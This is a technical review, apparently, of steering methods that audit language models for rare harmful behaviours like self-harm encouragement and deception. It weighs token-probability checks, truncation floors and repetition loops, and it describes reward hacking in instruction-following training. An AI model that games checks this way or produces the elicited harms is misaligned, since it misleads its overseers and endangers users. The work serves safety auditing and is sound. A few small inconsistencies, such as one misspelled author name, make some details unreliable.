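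Skapars and Manino also found that the high-scoring replies plain sampling eventually produced were not the ones steering had produced. This is weak evidence alone, since two long replies sampled independently will almost never be identical. The stronger evidence is that these plain replies were no more probable under LogitTilt than an earlier plain reply. An ideal sampler would have made each of them $1/B$ times as likely. LogitTilt must have raised the probability of other failures instead, so its transcripts may not resemble the failures users would usually see.

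### When the guide fails in different words

Any method that takes its examples of failure from a second distribution can have this problem. One forum discussion covered a method that extrapolates from blends of the target model and a copy that no longer refuses. A commenter objected that the copy's failures may be worded differently from the target's.

Suppose a judge counts mentions of either goblins or gremlins as the behaviour. The target mentions goblins once in a million replies and gremlins once in 100,000. The copy mentions goblins in half its replies and gremlins almost never. Blending in more of the copy makes goblins common enough to measure but leaves gremlins rare, so the extrapolation gives a rate of one in a million. The true rate is 11 times that, and nearly all of the target's failures are mentions of gremlins, which the auditor may never have seen in the samples.

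The commenter suggested limiting how many times more likely the second model can make any token. With a limit of 2, a token with a probability of 0.0001 could rise to 0.0002 at most, whereas a naturalness floor of 0.0001 would let it become almost certain. But the limits multiply over a reply, so a particular 100-token reply could still become up to $2^{100}$ times as likely.

Skapars and Manino found that behaviour presence depended heavily on the choice of guide. For self-harm encouragement, it was 58.8% when $q$ came from a copy of Qwen3.5-4B with its tendency to refuse removed, and 99.5% when $q$ came from the target model under a behaviour prompt. The geometric mean token probabilities were almost the same, at 36.4% and 37.1%. The gap in behaviour presence could be because removing a model's tendency to refuse doesn't necessarily make it produce the behaviour unprompted. An auditor who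 used only the copy would have got similarly plausible text but a much milder impression of the model.

Liu and colleagues measured a related bias by setting up each method to find extremely toxic stories, then lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the same samples. The true rate at the lower threshold was 2.9 in 10,000. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the activation steering of Angell and colleagues both gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the more extreme stories. The versions of the weighted ensemble that used the model's internal state were within about 2% of the true rate.

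Yang and colleagues warn that stable importance weights do not rule out such a gap, because failures missing from the samples do not affect the weights. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce a given event more often and penalises it for departing from the original. With GPT-2, it estimated the probability of one token appearing among the next ten as 1.29 in 100 million, close to the reference value of 1.44 in 100 million. The training could directly reward the probability of that token, but there is no equally simple signal for a behaviour such as encouraging a user's delusions, which a model can do in many ways.

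A plausible steered transcript is still good evidence that the target model can reach the failure from that conversation without making any single very improbable choice. An auditor can learn how often it does so, and what the failure usually looks like, by sampling from the same conversation without steering. In the six settings that Skapars and Manino tested, fewer than 900 unsteered replies per scenario were enough to find failures that scored as highly on average as the steered ones. A developer who skips this step and trains only on steered transcripts might remove a rare form of the failure and leave the common one in place.

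## What the averages detect and what they miss

Skapars and Manino set a lower limit on the average token probability of their elicited replies, but their final selection has no upper limit. A low average is a good reason to doubt a transcript, because the target model would rarely choose those tokens. An unusually high average is also a reason for doubt. Ordinary sampling occasionally picks an improbable token, so a long reply with too few improbable tokens probably came from some other process.

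### What an ordinary reply should score

When the target model samples in the usual way, its expected token probability at one position is $\sum_i p_i^2$. The expected surprisal there is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Over many such positions, the arithmetic mean approaches $\sum p_i^2$ and the geometric mean approaches $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

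In the earlier LogitTilt example, tokens A to D had ordinary probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04995 and 0.00005. The expected arithmetic mean is the sum of their squares, 0.555. The entropy is 0.746 nats, so the expected geometric mean is 0.474. Software that always outputs A would score 0.70 on both means, even though the model would produce B a quarter of the time.

Chance cannot explain a gap that large in a long reply. In this example, the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of 0.68 nats, so the average over 250 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.043 nats. About 95% of ordinary replies would have a geometric mean token probability between 0.43 and 0.52. The average surprisal of a reply consisting only of A's would be nine standard deviations from the expected value.

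In real text the distribution changes at every position and depends on everything before it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a sampled text gets longer, its average surprisal still converges to the average entropy of the distributions its tokens came from. They call a text *under-typical* if its surprisal is too high and *over-typical* if it is too low.

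In tests with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, text that each model had sampled stayed within two standard deviations of that model's entropy. For Llama, a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT were clearly under-typical, but excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were over-typical. Llama had evidently memorised both books, and it predicted them better than it predicts its own writing. Yet it would be very unlikely to reproduce such an excerpt in full by sampling. Even with a 99% chance of matching each token, it would deviate from the text after about 100 tokens on average.

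The expected score also depends on the sampling settings. Skapars and Manino sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not exclude improbable tokens, so the formulas apply directly to their baseline. A service might use the method in *p-less Sampling* (2025), which keeps only tokens at least as probable as the chance that a random draw is correct. If the model's probabilities are accurate, that chance is also $\sum p_i^2$. In the example, the cut-off would be 0.555, so only A would remain and a score of 0.70 would be ordinary.

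### How the steered replies scored

The table shows the average token probabilities, in per cent, for self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, best of eight | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| Beam search over the reply | 47.1 | 21.6 |
| Fixed bonus for related words | 50.4 | 24.8 |
| Sampling from the behaviour prompt alone | 41.1 | 13.4 |
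| LogitTilt | 54.4 | 37.1 |
| LogitTilt, corrected temperature | 51.6 | 31.7 |

The beam search tries several continuations of the reply at a time and keeps those that the judge rates as showing the behaviour most clearly. It scores below the baseline on both means. The fixed bonus is harder to detect. Its arithmetic mean is within the margin of error of the baseline, but its geometric mean is 2.7 points lower, which is probably too much to be chance.

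The arithmetic mean separates the methods so poorly partly because Skapars and Manino chose transcripts for the fixed bonus and LogitTilt that kept it at least as high as the baseline's. They did not constrain the geometric mean in this way, so it had more room to vary.

The arithmetic mean also barely reflects how improbable the rarest tokens are. Suppose a steering method changes two tokens in a 250-token reply, replacing one of probability 0.70 with one of 0.05, and another of probability 0.00005 with one of 0.05. The arithmetic mean falls by 0.24 percentage points. The geometric mean rises by 1.7%, because the second change removes 6.9 nats of surprisal and the first adds only 2.6.

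LogitTilt's high geometric mean comes largely from sharpening. Because LogitTilt adds log-probabilities, a token's probability is proportional to $p^{1+\beta}$ wherever $p$ and $q$ agree, which makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. At $\beta = 1.5$, the strength used in this setting, A's probability rises from 70% to 93%, while B's falls from 25% to 7% and C's from 5% to 0.1%. The expected arithmetic mean rises from 0.555 to 0.667 and the geometric mean from 0.474 to 0.649, even though the text contains none of the target behaviour.

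Sharpening at some positions can hide steering at others. With the values of $q$ from the earlier example, which favour C and D, the same $\beta$ gives an arithmetic mean of only 0.31 and a geometric mean of 0.21. But if the method steered three positions in ten this strongly and sharpened the other seven, the whole reply would average 0.56 and 0.46, almost exactly the scores of ordinary text.

Skapars and Manino raised the temperature to offset the sharpening. This brought the arithmetic mean back to about the baseline and cut LogitTilt's lead in the geometric mean from 9.6 points to 4.2, so sharpening seems to explain more than half of that lead. Part of the rest may come from multiplying the two distributions, which makes a token rare if either one gives it a low probability. The naturalness floor explains little, since removing it changed the arithmetic mean by half a point.

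For Phi-4-mini, tuning set $\beta$ to zero for racial bias and strategic deception, and the arithmetic mean for BLOOM-WILT's replies was within two points of the baseline. For the other six behaviours, $\beta$ was between 1.5 and 4, and the mean was 10 to 23 points above the baseline. For political bias, it was 70.3%, compared with 48.2% for the baseline. Skapars and Manino count a higher score as better, but a developer could fairly object that Phi-4-mini does not normally write such predictable text. Overall, BLOOM-WILT exceeded the baseline by more than five points in 15 of the 32 settings.

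Text from a different model can also meet a minimum average probability. When Skapars and Manino scored Phi-4-mini's steered replies under Qwen3.5-4B, the arithmetic mean was 55.3%, compared with 54.1% for Qwen's own ordinary replies, averaged over the eight behaviours. The geometric mean separated the two models' steered replies better, at 28.5% for Phi's and 41.8% for Qwen's. The comparison is rough because the replies came from different conversations, but an auditor could not have used the arithmetic mean to show that Qwen wrote the text.

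### Why loops score well

Repetition is the most familiar way for bad text to get a high score. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that a language model gives a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Once a model has repeated itself a few times, another repeat may be the most probable continuation.

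GPT-2 Large continued the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, generating 5,000 passages with each of several methods for choosing tokens. A passage was counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The geometric means in the table are converted from the reported perplexities.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Geometric mean | Repetitive passages |
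|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 8.1% | 0.28% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 4.4% | 0.22% |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 28.7% | 8.86% |
| Beam search for the most probable text | 1.48 | 67.6% | 28.94% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 66.7% | 73.66% |

Ranking these sources by geometric mean would put the two most repetitive first and ordinary sampling last, below the human text. The model's own samples were often incoherent, which Holtzman and colleagues attribute to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up fairly often. Once the model has sampled a few of these, it has to continue from a strange context. Newer models may handle such contexts better, but in this experiment the on-policy text was less natural than the human text.

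Researchers disagree about the cause of the loops. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that training a model to predict one word at a time favours bland text, whereas people avoid stating the obvious. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) finds that the share of repetitive words in the training data has a large effect on looping. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that 43% of short word sequences were repeats in text generated by always choosing the most probable token, compared with 0.5% in human text.

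Repetition can hide an improbable token such as E, which had probability 0.0001 in the earlier five-token reply. Suppose the model writes the same five tokens ten times, and every token after the first pass has probability 0.95. The arithmetic mean rises from 0.60 to 0.92, and the geometric mean rises from 0.125 to 0.78.

Skapars and Manino expect the geometric mean and the minimum token probability to catch such loops, because the repeated phrase is often improbable the first time it appears. When it is, the minimum catches the loop, since it stays at 0.0001 however often the phrase repeats. The geometric mean catches only short loops, because each repeat adds probable tokens that raise the mean. If the phrase is fairly probable the first time, neither measure will catch the loop.

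With FLRT, the perplexity penalty rewarded the repetition it should have suppressed. Adding a separate repetition penalty did not help.

Comparing a text's surprisal with its own entropy can still miss repetitive loops. Inside a loop the model is nearly certain of the next token, so the entropy is also low and the two can match. Mudireddy and colleagues point out that some of their long samples were repetitive or ungrammatical and still behaved as the theorem predicts. Their test can show that text is too predictable for a sampled reply, but a loop that the model produced by itself will pass. An auditor can catch many such loops by counting repeated phrases.

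### The likelihood trap

Human raters also prefer text of middling probability. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations from GPT-2, each 30 tokens long, on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with the log-probability of the whole continuation until it reached −58.09, then fell. Assuming natural logarithms, this peak corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.14. Zhang and colleagues call the fall the *likelihood trap*.

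In their examples, a sensible continuation of a sports report had a log-probability of −74, one that copied the report's opening had −14, and a string of garbled names had −229. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples had a log-probability above the peak, so normal sampling will rarely produce text in that range, but a search that favors high probability may.

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose as an explanation that people expect a text to carry a certain amount of information, so too much makes it hard to follow and too little makes it dull. To test this on stories and news summaries, they drew 100 samples for each prompt and estimated the model's entropy from the average surprisal of whole samples. They then asked people to rate human-written texts and texts generated in several ways.

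Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the estimated entropy got significantly higher ratings on average. The worst-rated texts tended to have too little surprisal rather than too much. This may partly reflect the choice of generation methods, since several of them search for probable text.

Their procedure would suit an audit better than a fixed threshold, which would be hard to set because the baseline's arithmetic mean in the BLOOM-WILT experiments ranged from 42% to 71% depending on the model and behaviour. An auditor could sample 100 ordinary replies to the same conversation and check where the elicited reply falls among them. Because the comparison uses separate replies, a loop would stand out unless the model often loops in that conversation. A score outside the usual range would not be conclusive, because a behaviour that involves stock phrases could be unusually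 predictable even without steering.

### A lower and an upper bound

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested limits on both sides. They studied requests with an added constraint that a program can check, such as using exactly five numbers. A model can pass the check without answering the request. Given that constraint, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote little more than a list of five numbers. Its answer scored 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 without the constraint.

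Training a model to satisfy the program makes this worse. To counter it, Yoon and colleagues added a reward that scores how probable the reply is under the original model, given the request without the constraint. They first rewarded higher probability without limit, then set two bounds for each request, using replies the model wrote before training. The lower bound is the score of its reply to the request with the constraint, and the upper bound is the score of its reply to the request alone. A reply between the bounds earns a bonus if it satisfies at least part of the constraint. A reply below the lower bound earns only the program's reward, and one above the upper bound earns nothing.

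The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated quality from 1 to 10. The log-probability is the average per token.

| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality | Log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Program plus unlimited probability reward | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
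| Upper bound only | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Lower bound only | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Both bounds | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the unlimited reward, the mean log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the geometric mean probability rose from 0.22 to 0.51. But quality halved, because the model learned to write long, repetitive replies. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Replies became short and improbable with only an upper bound, and drifted towards being too probable with only a lower bound, though much less than under the unlimited reward.

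Only the version with both bounds met more constraints without reducing quality. Quality rose negligibly, from 3.98 to 4.01, and the model met far fewer constraints than with the program's reward alone. Yoon and colleagues compared single bounds on one small model, but the full method also roughly preserved quality on average across five model configurations. Making the range between the bounds somewhat narrower or wider had little effect.

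Their setting is training, whereas an auditor searches for a transcript and leaves the model unchanged. But both have the same weakness, because any process that tries many options and keeps the most probable will tend to find repetitive text if the model assigns it a high probability. LogitTilt doesn't search for probable text in that way, but the auditor favors it when choosing among rounds, so an upper bound on probability would be a simple precaution.

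### What people find unnatural

Probability is only a proxy for how natural people find a text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about reviews altered by nine attacks that change words to fool a classifier. Participants suspected that a computer had altered the text in 60% of these reviews and in 21% of the originals.

Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated as not clear, but only 26% of those they rated as very clear. Token probability can miss unclear meaning, because a sentence can be locally predictable and still make no sense as a whole.

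The study also reports that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors. This finding is less certain, because the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, and the analysis may have mistakenly counted "yes" as a report of errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that an automatic grammar checker disagreed with the participants, and they advise against replacing human raters with automatic checks.

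*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) used a stricter definition of naturalness, asking raters whether a text was coherent, well formed and likely to be written by a person. It compared attacks that swap words in an existing text with a language model that writes a new text around a few chosen words. On hate speech, raters judged 73% of the texts from the paper's best generator to be natural, compared with 53% for TextFooler, a word-swapping attack. But the generator's texts fooled the classifier only 21% of the time, compared with 69% for TextFooler. An auditor who looked only at LogitTilt's scores might overlook this trade-off.

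Neither of these studies compared its ratings with token probabilities, and both concern classifier inputs rather than chatbot replies. Zhang and colleagues and Meister and colleagues made that comparison, but with much older models than those Skapars and Manino audited. Human ratings of steered and ordinary replies to the same messages would show whether LogitTilt's high scores correspond to text that people find natural. They could not show whether the target model would have written that text, since people can find a reply fluent even if the model would almost never produce it.

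## Whether a probability floor keeps out degenerate text

Skapars and Manino set a naturalness floor, a minimum probability of 0.0001 for each token, which keeps out the most improbable tokens, including any that an average would hide in a long reply. The floor is much less effective against degenerate text, which loops, rambles or turns into gibberish, because a loop consists mostly of probable tokens and a long run of gibberish can consist of tokens that are each just probable enough to pass.

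### Rules that cut off the tail

Engineers have long used similar rules to improve ordinary text generation. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why the least probable tokens, known as the tail, are unreliable. Training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears, so the model learns to give a little to every word. Drawing just one of these improbable words can do lasting damage to the text. In their example, a model predicts each word from the previous four, with uniform noise mixed in. Its text turns to nonsense as soon as it draws a word from the noise, because the resulting context never appeared in its training data.

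Top-k sampling limits the number of tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling limits their combined probability. Three other rules set a minimum probability for each token. *Epsilon sampling* keeps every token with a probability above a fixed value, $\varepsilon$. *Eta sampling* also starts from $\varepsilon$ but lowers the cutoff when the model is very uncertain. *Min-p sampling* keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

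The naturalness floor is epsilon sampling with one change. Epsilon sampling draws from the surviving tokens in proportion to their ordinary probability $p$. LogitTilt applies the same test to $p$ but draws from a different distribution:

$$\Pr(y_t) \propto \begin{cases} p(y_t)\, q(y_t)^{\beta} & \text{if } p(y_t) \ge 0.0001 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary epsilon sampling. Hewitt and colleagues tried five values of $\varepsilon$, and 0.0001 was the lowest, so the floor is lenient by their standards.

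Earlier steering methods also used one distribution to limit which tokens were allowed and another to choose among them. *DExperts* (2021) removes the base model's low-probability tokens before applying the steering, so the steering cannot bring them back. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one. In one example, the token with the highest ratio was "NetMessage", although the large model gave it a probability of only three in a billion. The method therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model.

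LogitTilt has to apply the floor before steering. In the earlier four-token example, steering raises token D's share from 0.005% to 0.27%, so D would easily pass a floor applied afterward.

Speculative decoding has a similar structure. It speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which a large model then checks together. As Sharma (2026) explains in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, the exact version accepts or replaces drafted tokens at random in a way that preserves the large model's distribution. Faster versions accept any token whose probability under the large model exceeds a threshold. One of these, which *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) describes as "lossy", uses the same formula as eta sampling. The naturalness floor is lossy in the same sense, because the target model could have produced every token that passes but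 would not produce such texts at the same rate.

### One cutoff for confident and open-ended steps

A fixed cutoff does not change with the model's confidence. Suppose that at a confident step the target gives one token a probability of 0.96 and 200 others 0.0002 each. At an open-ended step, it gives 50 tokens 0.01 each and 10,000 others 0.00005 each. The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps.

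| Rule | Confident step | Open-ended step |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p, share of 0.95 | 1 | 9,050 |
| Epsilon, 0.0001 (the floor) | 201 | 50 |
| Eta, 0.0001 | 201 | 10,050 |
| Min-p, fraction of 0.05 | 1 | 50 |

At the confident step, the floor keeps tokens that are 4,800 times less probable than the most likely one. At the open-ended step, it bans tokens that are only 200 times less probable than the most likely ones, and the banned tokens make up half of the total probability. Hewitt and colleagues call this second error a clear failure of epsilon sampling, because the rule can allow fewer words when more are plausible.

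For a steered reply, the first error seems worse. Suppose the behaviour prompt gives a probability of 0.001 to the favourite token and 0.9 to one of the 200 rare tokens. At $\beta = 3$, LogitTilt would draw the rare token almost every time, and the floor would not exclude it.

Eta sampling corrects only the second error. Its cutoff is

$$\min\left(\varepsilon, \; \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, e^{-H}\right),$$

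where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $e^H$ is the effective number of choices. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the cutoff stays at 0.0001 until the model has more than 100 effective choices. The open-ended step has about 1,400, which lowers the cutoff to 0.000007, so every token survives. But the formula can never raise the cutoff above $\varepsilon$, so it changes nothing at the confident step.

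Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, sets the cutoff at a fraction of the most likely token's probability, so the cutoff rises when the model is confident. A fraction of 0.05 is too strict for the open-ended step here, but 0.001 would suit both steps, banning all 200 rare tokens at the confident step and keeping all 10,050 tokens at the open-ended one. Skapars and Manino report no test of a relative floor.

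The evidence that adaptive cutoffs produce better text is mixed. In tests with GPT-2, Hewitt and colleagues found that epsilon and eta sampling scored nearly the same on an automatic measure of resemblance to human writing. People preferred eta to top-p by 53% to 40%, but were not asked to compare eta with epsilon. Nguyen and colleagues report that at a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of a set of maths problems with min-p and less than 1% with top-p, epsilon or eta. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (*Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, 2025) found that min-p did no better than top-p or top-k on these problems when every method got the same number of tuning attempts.

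Eta sampling is also weak at high temperatures. In a creative-writing test in *Min-k Sampling* (2026), its win rate with Llama 3 8B was 52.6% at a temperature of 1 but zero at a higher temperature. This is probably because raising the temperature flattens the distribution and increases its entropy, which lowers the cutoff when low-probability tokens are most likely to degrade the text.

### What changed without the floor

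Skapars and Manino tested the floor by removing it, again for self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B. The minimum token probability fell by a factor of 15, from 0.013% to 0.00087%. Behaviour presence barely changed, from 99.5% to 99.6%. The arithmetic mean rose from 54.4% to 54.9%, and the geometric mean changed by at most one percentage point.

The minimum is so much more sensitive because a single token can set it. Without a floor, token D has about an even chance of appearing in 250 steps like the example's, but one D would lower the arithmetic mean of a 250-token reply by only about 0.2 percentage points and the geometric mean by about 1.3. The example uses a steering strength of 3. At this experiment's strength of 1.5, D's share would be 0.06% and its chance of appearing about 13%, so the floor would make even less difference.

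The floor mattered more when Skapars and Manino sampled from the behaviour prompt alone. Adding it raised the arithmetic mean from 41.1% to 48.3% and the geometric mean from 13.4% to 24.2%, while behaviour presence stayed at 99% or above. In this version, only the floor blocks tokens that have almost no probability under the target model. Token D has a probability of one half under the behaviour prompt, so without a floor the software would draw it half the time.

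The floor may also have improved the tokens that followed. The rise in the geometric mean corresponds to a fall of 0.59 nats in average surprisal. Every banned token has a surprisal above 9.2 nats, while the tokens in the text with the floor averaged about 1.4, so if the replacements were typical of that text, at most about one token in 13 had been below the floor. Replacing those would explain only about half of the rise in the arithmetic mean. Much of the rest could come from later tokens, which would no longer follow a strange word.

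Even with the floor, these replies were less probable than ordinary ones, which averaged 51.4% and 27.8% on the two means. Mixing in the target's own distribution, as LogitTilt does, helped more than the floor did.

A strict cutoff can also change results by itself. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive methods meant to stop models from describing objects that are not in an image. Some of the reported gains came from the cutoff alone, because it removed so many options that sampling almost always chose the top token. A good control is to apply the cutoff without the contrast, as *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) does. LogitTilt's success in this setting can't be a side effect of its floor, since it was just as successful without one.

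The floor may have had little degenerate text to remove. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on maths and multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered six models' multiple-choice scores by 17 to 38 percentage points, mostly because replies ran to the length limit or never gave an answer. La Rosa tried truncation on four of these six, and it recovered most of the loss. But on six models that had stayed accurate, no truncation method beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.

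La Rosa tested 13 models, including two that Skapars and Manino audited. Gemma-4-E4B stayed accurate even at temperature 1.3, while Llama-3.2-3B collapsed at 1.3 but not at 1, the temperature used in the audits. This evidence is indirect because La Rosa tested neither a fixed probability floor nor steered text.

### Text that passes the floor

Because the floor checks one token at a time, a reply can pass even if it is extremely improbable as a whole. A 250-token reply in which every token had a probability of exactly 0.0001 would pass, although its total probability would be $10^{-1000}$, too low for any realistic amount of ordinary sampling to produce it.

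*Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives the general rule that the divergence between two distributions over texts, measured as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Under the floor, steering can make a token at most 10,000 times as likely, so each step can add at most 9.2 nats and 250 steps can add about 2,300, a limit so loose that it excludes almost nothing. LogitTilt's replies are far below this limit, but an auditor can only tell this from their geometric mean of 37.1%, because the floor would also allow replies much closer to the limit.

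A floor also changes the distribution without steering, because the software rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens after each cut. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) describes Kempton and Burrell's measure of this distortion, which is 1 divided by the product of the shares of probability kept at each step. If the floor removed 1% of the probability at every step, a 250-token text that survived would become about 12 times as likely. Ten steps like the open-ended one above would make it about 1,000 times as likely. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that, for some models, the distortion from cutting and rescaling at each step grows in proportion to the length of the text.

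Loops pass the floor easily because each repeat makes the next one more probable. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by taking the openings of Wikipedia biographies and repeating the last three tokens five more times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of its continuations with top-p, 26% with eta and 23% with epsilon. Top-p probably did worst because it often removes every token except the one that continues the loop. A low fixed cutoff leaves other tokens available, but the test did not include plain sampling, so it doesn't show that a floor reduces looping.

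LogitTilt may even make loops harder to leave. Suppose the target gives a probability of 0.95 to the token that continues a loop and 0.05 to one other token, which would end it. If the probabilities are the same under the behaviour prompt, a steering strength of 1.5 cuts the chance of leaving at each step from 5% to 0.06%. The floor has no effect here because both tokens are far above it.

The floor can also exclude behaviour that users would see. If the target gave "goblin" a probability of 0.00005 at each of 250 positions, about 1.2% of ordinary replies would mention goblins, but the floor would ban the word every time. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation could stop models from discussing topics that are already rare, and they think its effects on whole texts are very difficult to work out. This is a serious drawback for an audit looking for rare behaviour.

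Raising the floor would exclude more degenerate text, but also more valid text. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) proves that if valid and invalid tokens overlap in probability at many steps, a cutoff strict enough to make nearly all the remaining texts valid must discard most of the valid ones. For example, losing 5% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps would leave only 8% of the valid texts.

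A budget for the whole reply might be a better remedy for accumulated drift. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one in training, tightening the limit on each token as the earlier tokens drift further. An auditor could add up how far steering had raised the log-probability of each token drawn, and the software could return to ordinary sampling once the budget was nearly used up. With a budget of 20 nats, that would happen after eight draws that steering had made 12 times as likely. This would limit drift, though the model could still fall into a loop.

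### Probability clamping

*Probability clamping* sounds like a similar safeguard but limits a different probability. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, train a model to write harmful text for safety tests. A separate reward model scores the text, having learned from pairs of responses in which one is better for the purpose. If the better response scores $r_1$ and the other $r_2$, the reward model's probability of preferring the better one is

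$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

While training the reward model, Fang and colleagues replace any $P$ below 0.4 with 0.4 and any $P$ above 0.6 with 0.6. They put no limit on the probability of any token.

Clamping was meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its trainers intended. Without it, the model kept returning to a few harmful themes that scored well, even when they had nothing to do with the request. Clamping raised the model's coherence from 2.82 to 3.24 on a five-point scale and its diversity score by about 43%. Another language model judged coherence, and the main experiments covered only one base model, Llama 3 8B.

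Their explanation of why clamping works is less convincing. They argue that it keeps the reward model learning from pairs it already ranks confidently. But in a standard implementation, a clamped value has zero gradient, so the reward model learns nothing from pairs outside the range. $P$ reaches 0.6 when the scores differ by only 0.41, so clamping may work simply by stopping training from widening the gap further. It would also stop the reward model from learning from the pairs it gets most wrong.

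Clamping therefore addresses a training failure, in which a model repeats whatever its reward model scores too highly. LogitTilt does not need it because it involves no training. Clamping also provides no evidence that a text is on-policy, because the newly trained model may produce a coherent response that the original model would almost never produce. The floor instead addresses a sampling failure, by excluding individual tokens to which the target model assigns almost no probability.

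## What an improbable token says about the method

One token below the naturalness floor is weak evidence that anyone tampered with a text, because ordinary sampling produces such tokens too. Suppose that at every step, tokens below the floor hold 0.1% of the target model's probability. The chance that a plain sample of $N$ tokens contains at least one of them is then $1 - 0.999^N$. This is 53% for 750 tokens, the most that a three-turn transcript in the BLOOM-WILT audits can contain, and more than 99.9% for 7,500 tokens. A long text with no such token is therefore unusual, and suggests that some rule removed them.

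Both conclusions depend on the figure of 0.1%. In the earlier four-token example, only token D was below the floor, and its probability was 0.005%. At that rate, a plain sample of 750 tokens has a 4% chance of containing a D, and a sample of 7,500 tokens has a 31% chance. An auditor can calculate the rate for a given text, because scoring the text produces the target model's whole distribution at every step. Adding up the total probability of the tokens below the floor at each step gives the expected number of such tokens.

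### The least probable token in 100 transcripts

Skapars and Mino report a minimum token probability for each method they tried on self-harm encouragement with Qwen3.5-4B. They give the minima in per cent but the floor as a fraction, $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ (0.01%), so the table converts the minima to fractions.

| Method | Reply sampled plainly? | Minimum (fraction) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, one attempt | Yes | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
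| BEAST-in | Yes | $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| G-PAIR | Yes | $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| FLRT | Yes | $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Plain sampling, best of eight | Yes | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Beam search over the reply | No | $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Fixed bonus for related words | No | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| LogitTilt without its floor | No | $8.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| BLOOM-WILT | No | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
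| LogitTilt | No | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

A forum post by Skapars that summarises the paper prints the same minima without a per cent sign, which would make LogitTilt's minimum 1.3% instead of 0.013%. The minima must be percentages. If they were fractions, the least probable token in the run without a floor would have had a probability of 0.00087, which is above the floor, so the floor would have had nothing to remove.

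The paper also doesn't state how it combined the minima of 100 transcripts. The reported number is almost certainly the lowest probability of any token in the whole set, because the table gives standard errors for the means but not for the minimum, and an appendix refers to a similar column as the "single worst token". An average of the 100 minima is also implausible, since it could be as low as $10^{-8}$ only if every transcript had a token with a probability of one in a million or less.

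The minimum for plain sampling is therefore the probability of the least likely of up to 75,000 tokens, and such a low value is unremarkable in a sample that large. A sample of 75,000 would contain about one token with a probability of $10^{-8}$ or less if such tokens together made up 0.0013% of the total probability at each step. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, they could make up as much as 0.2%.

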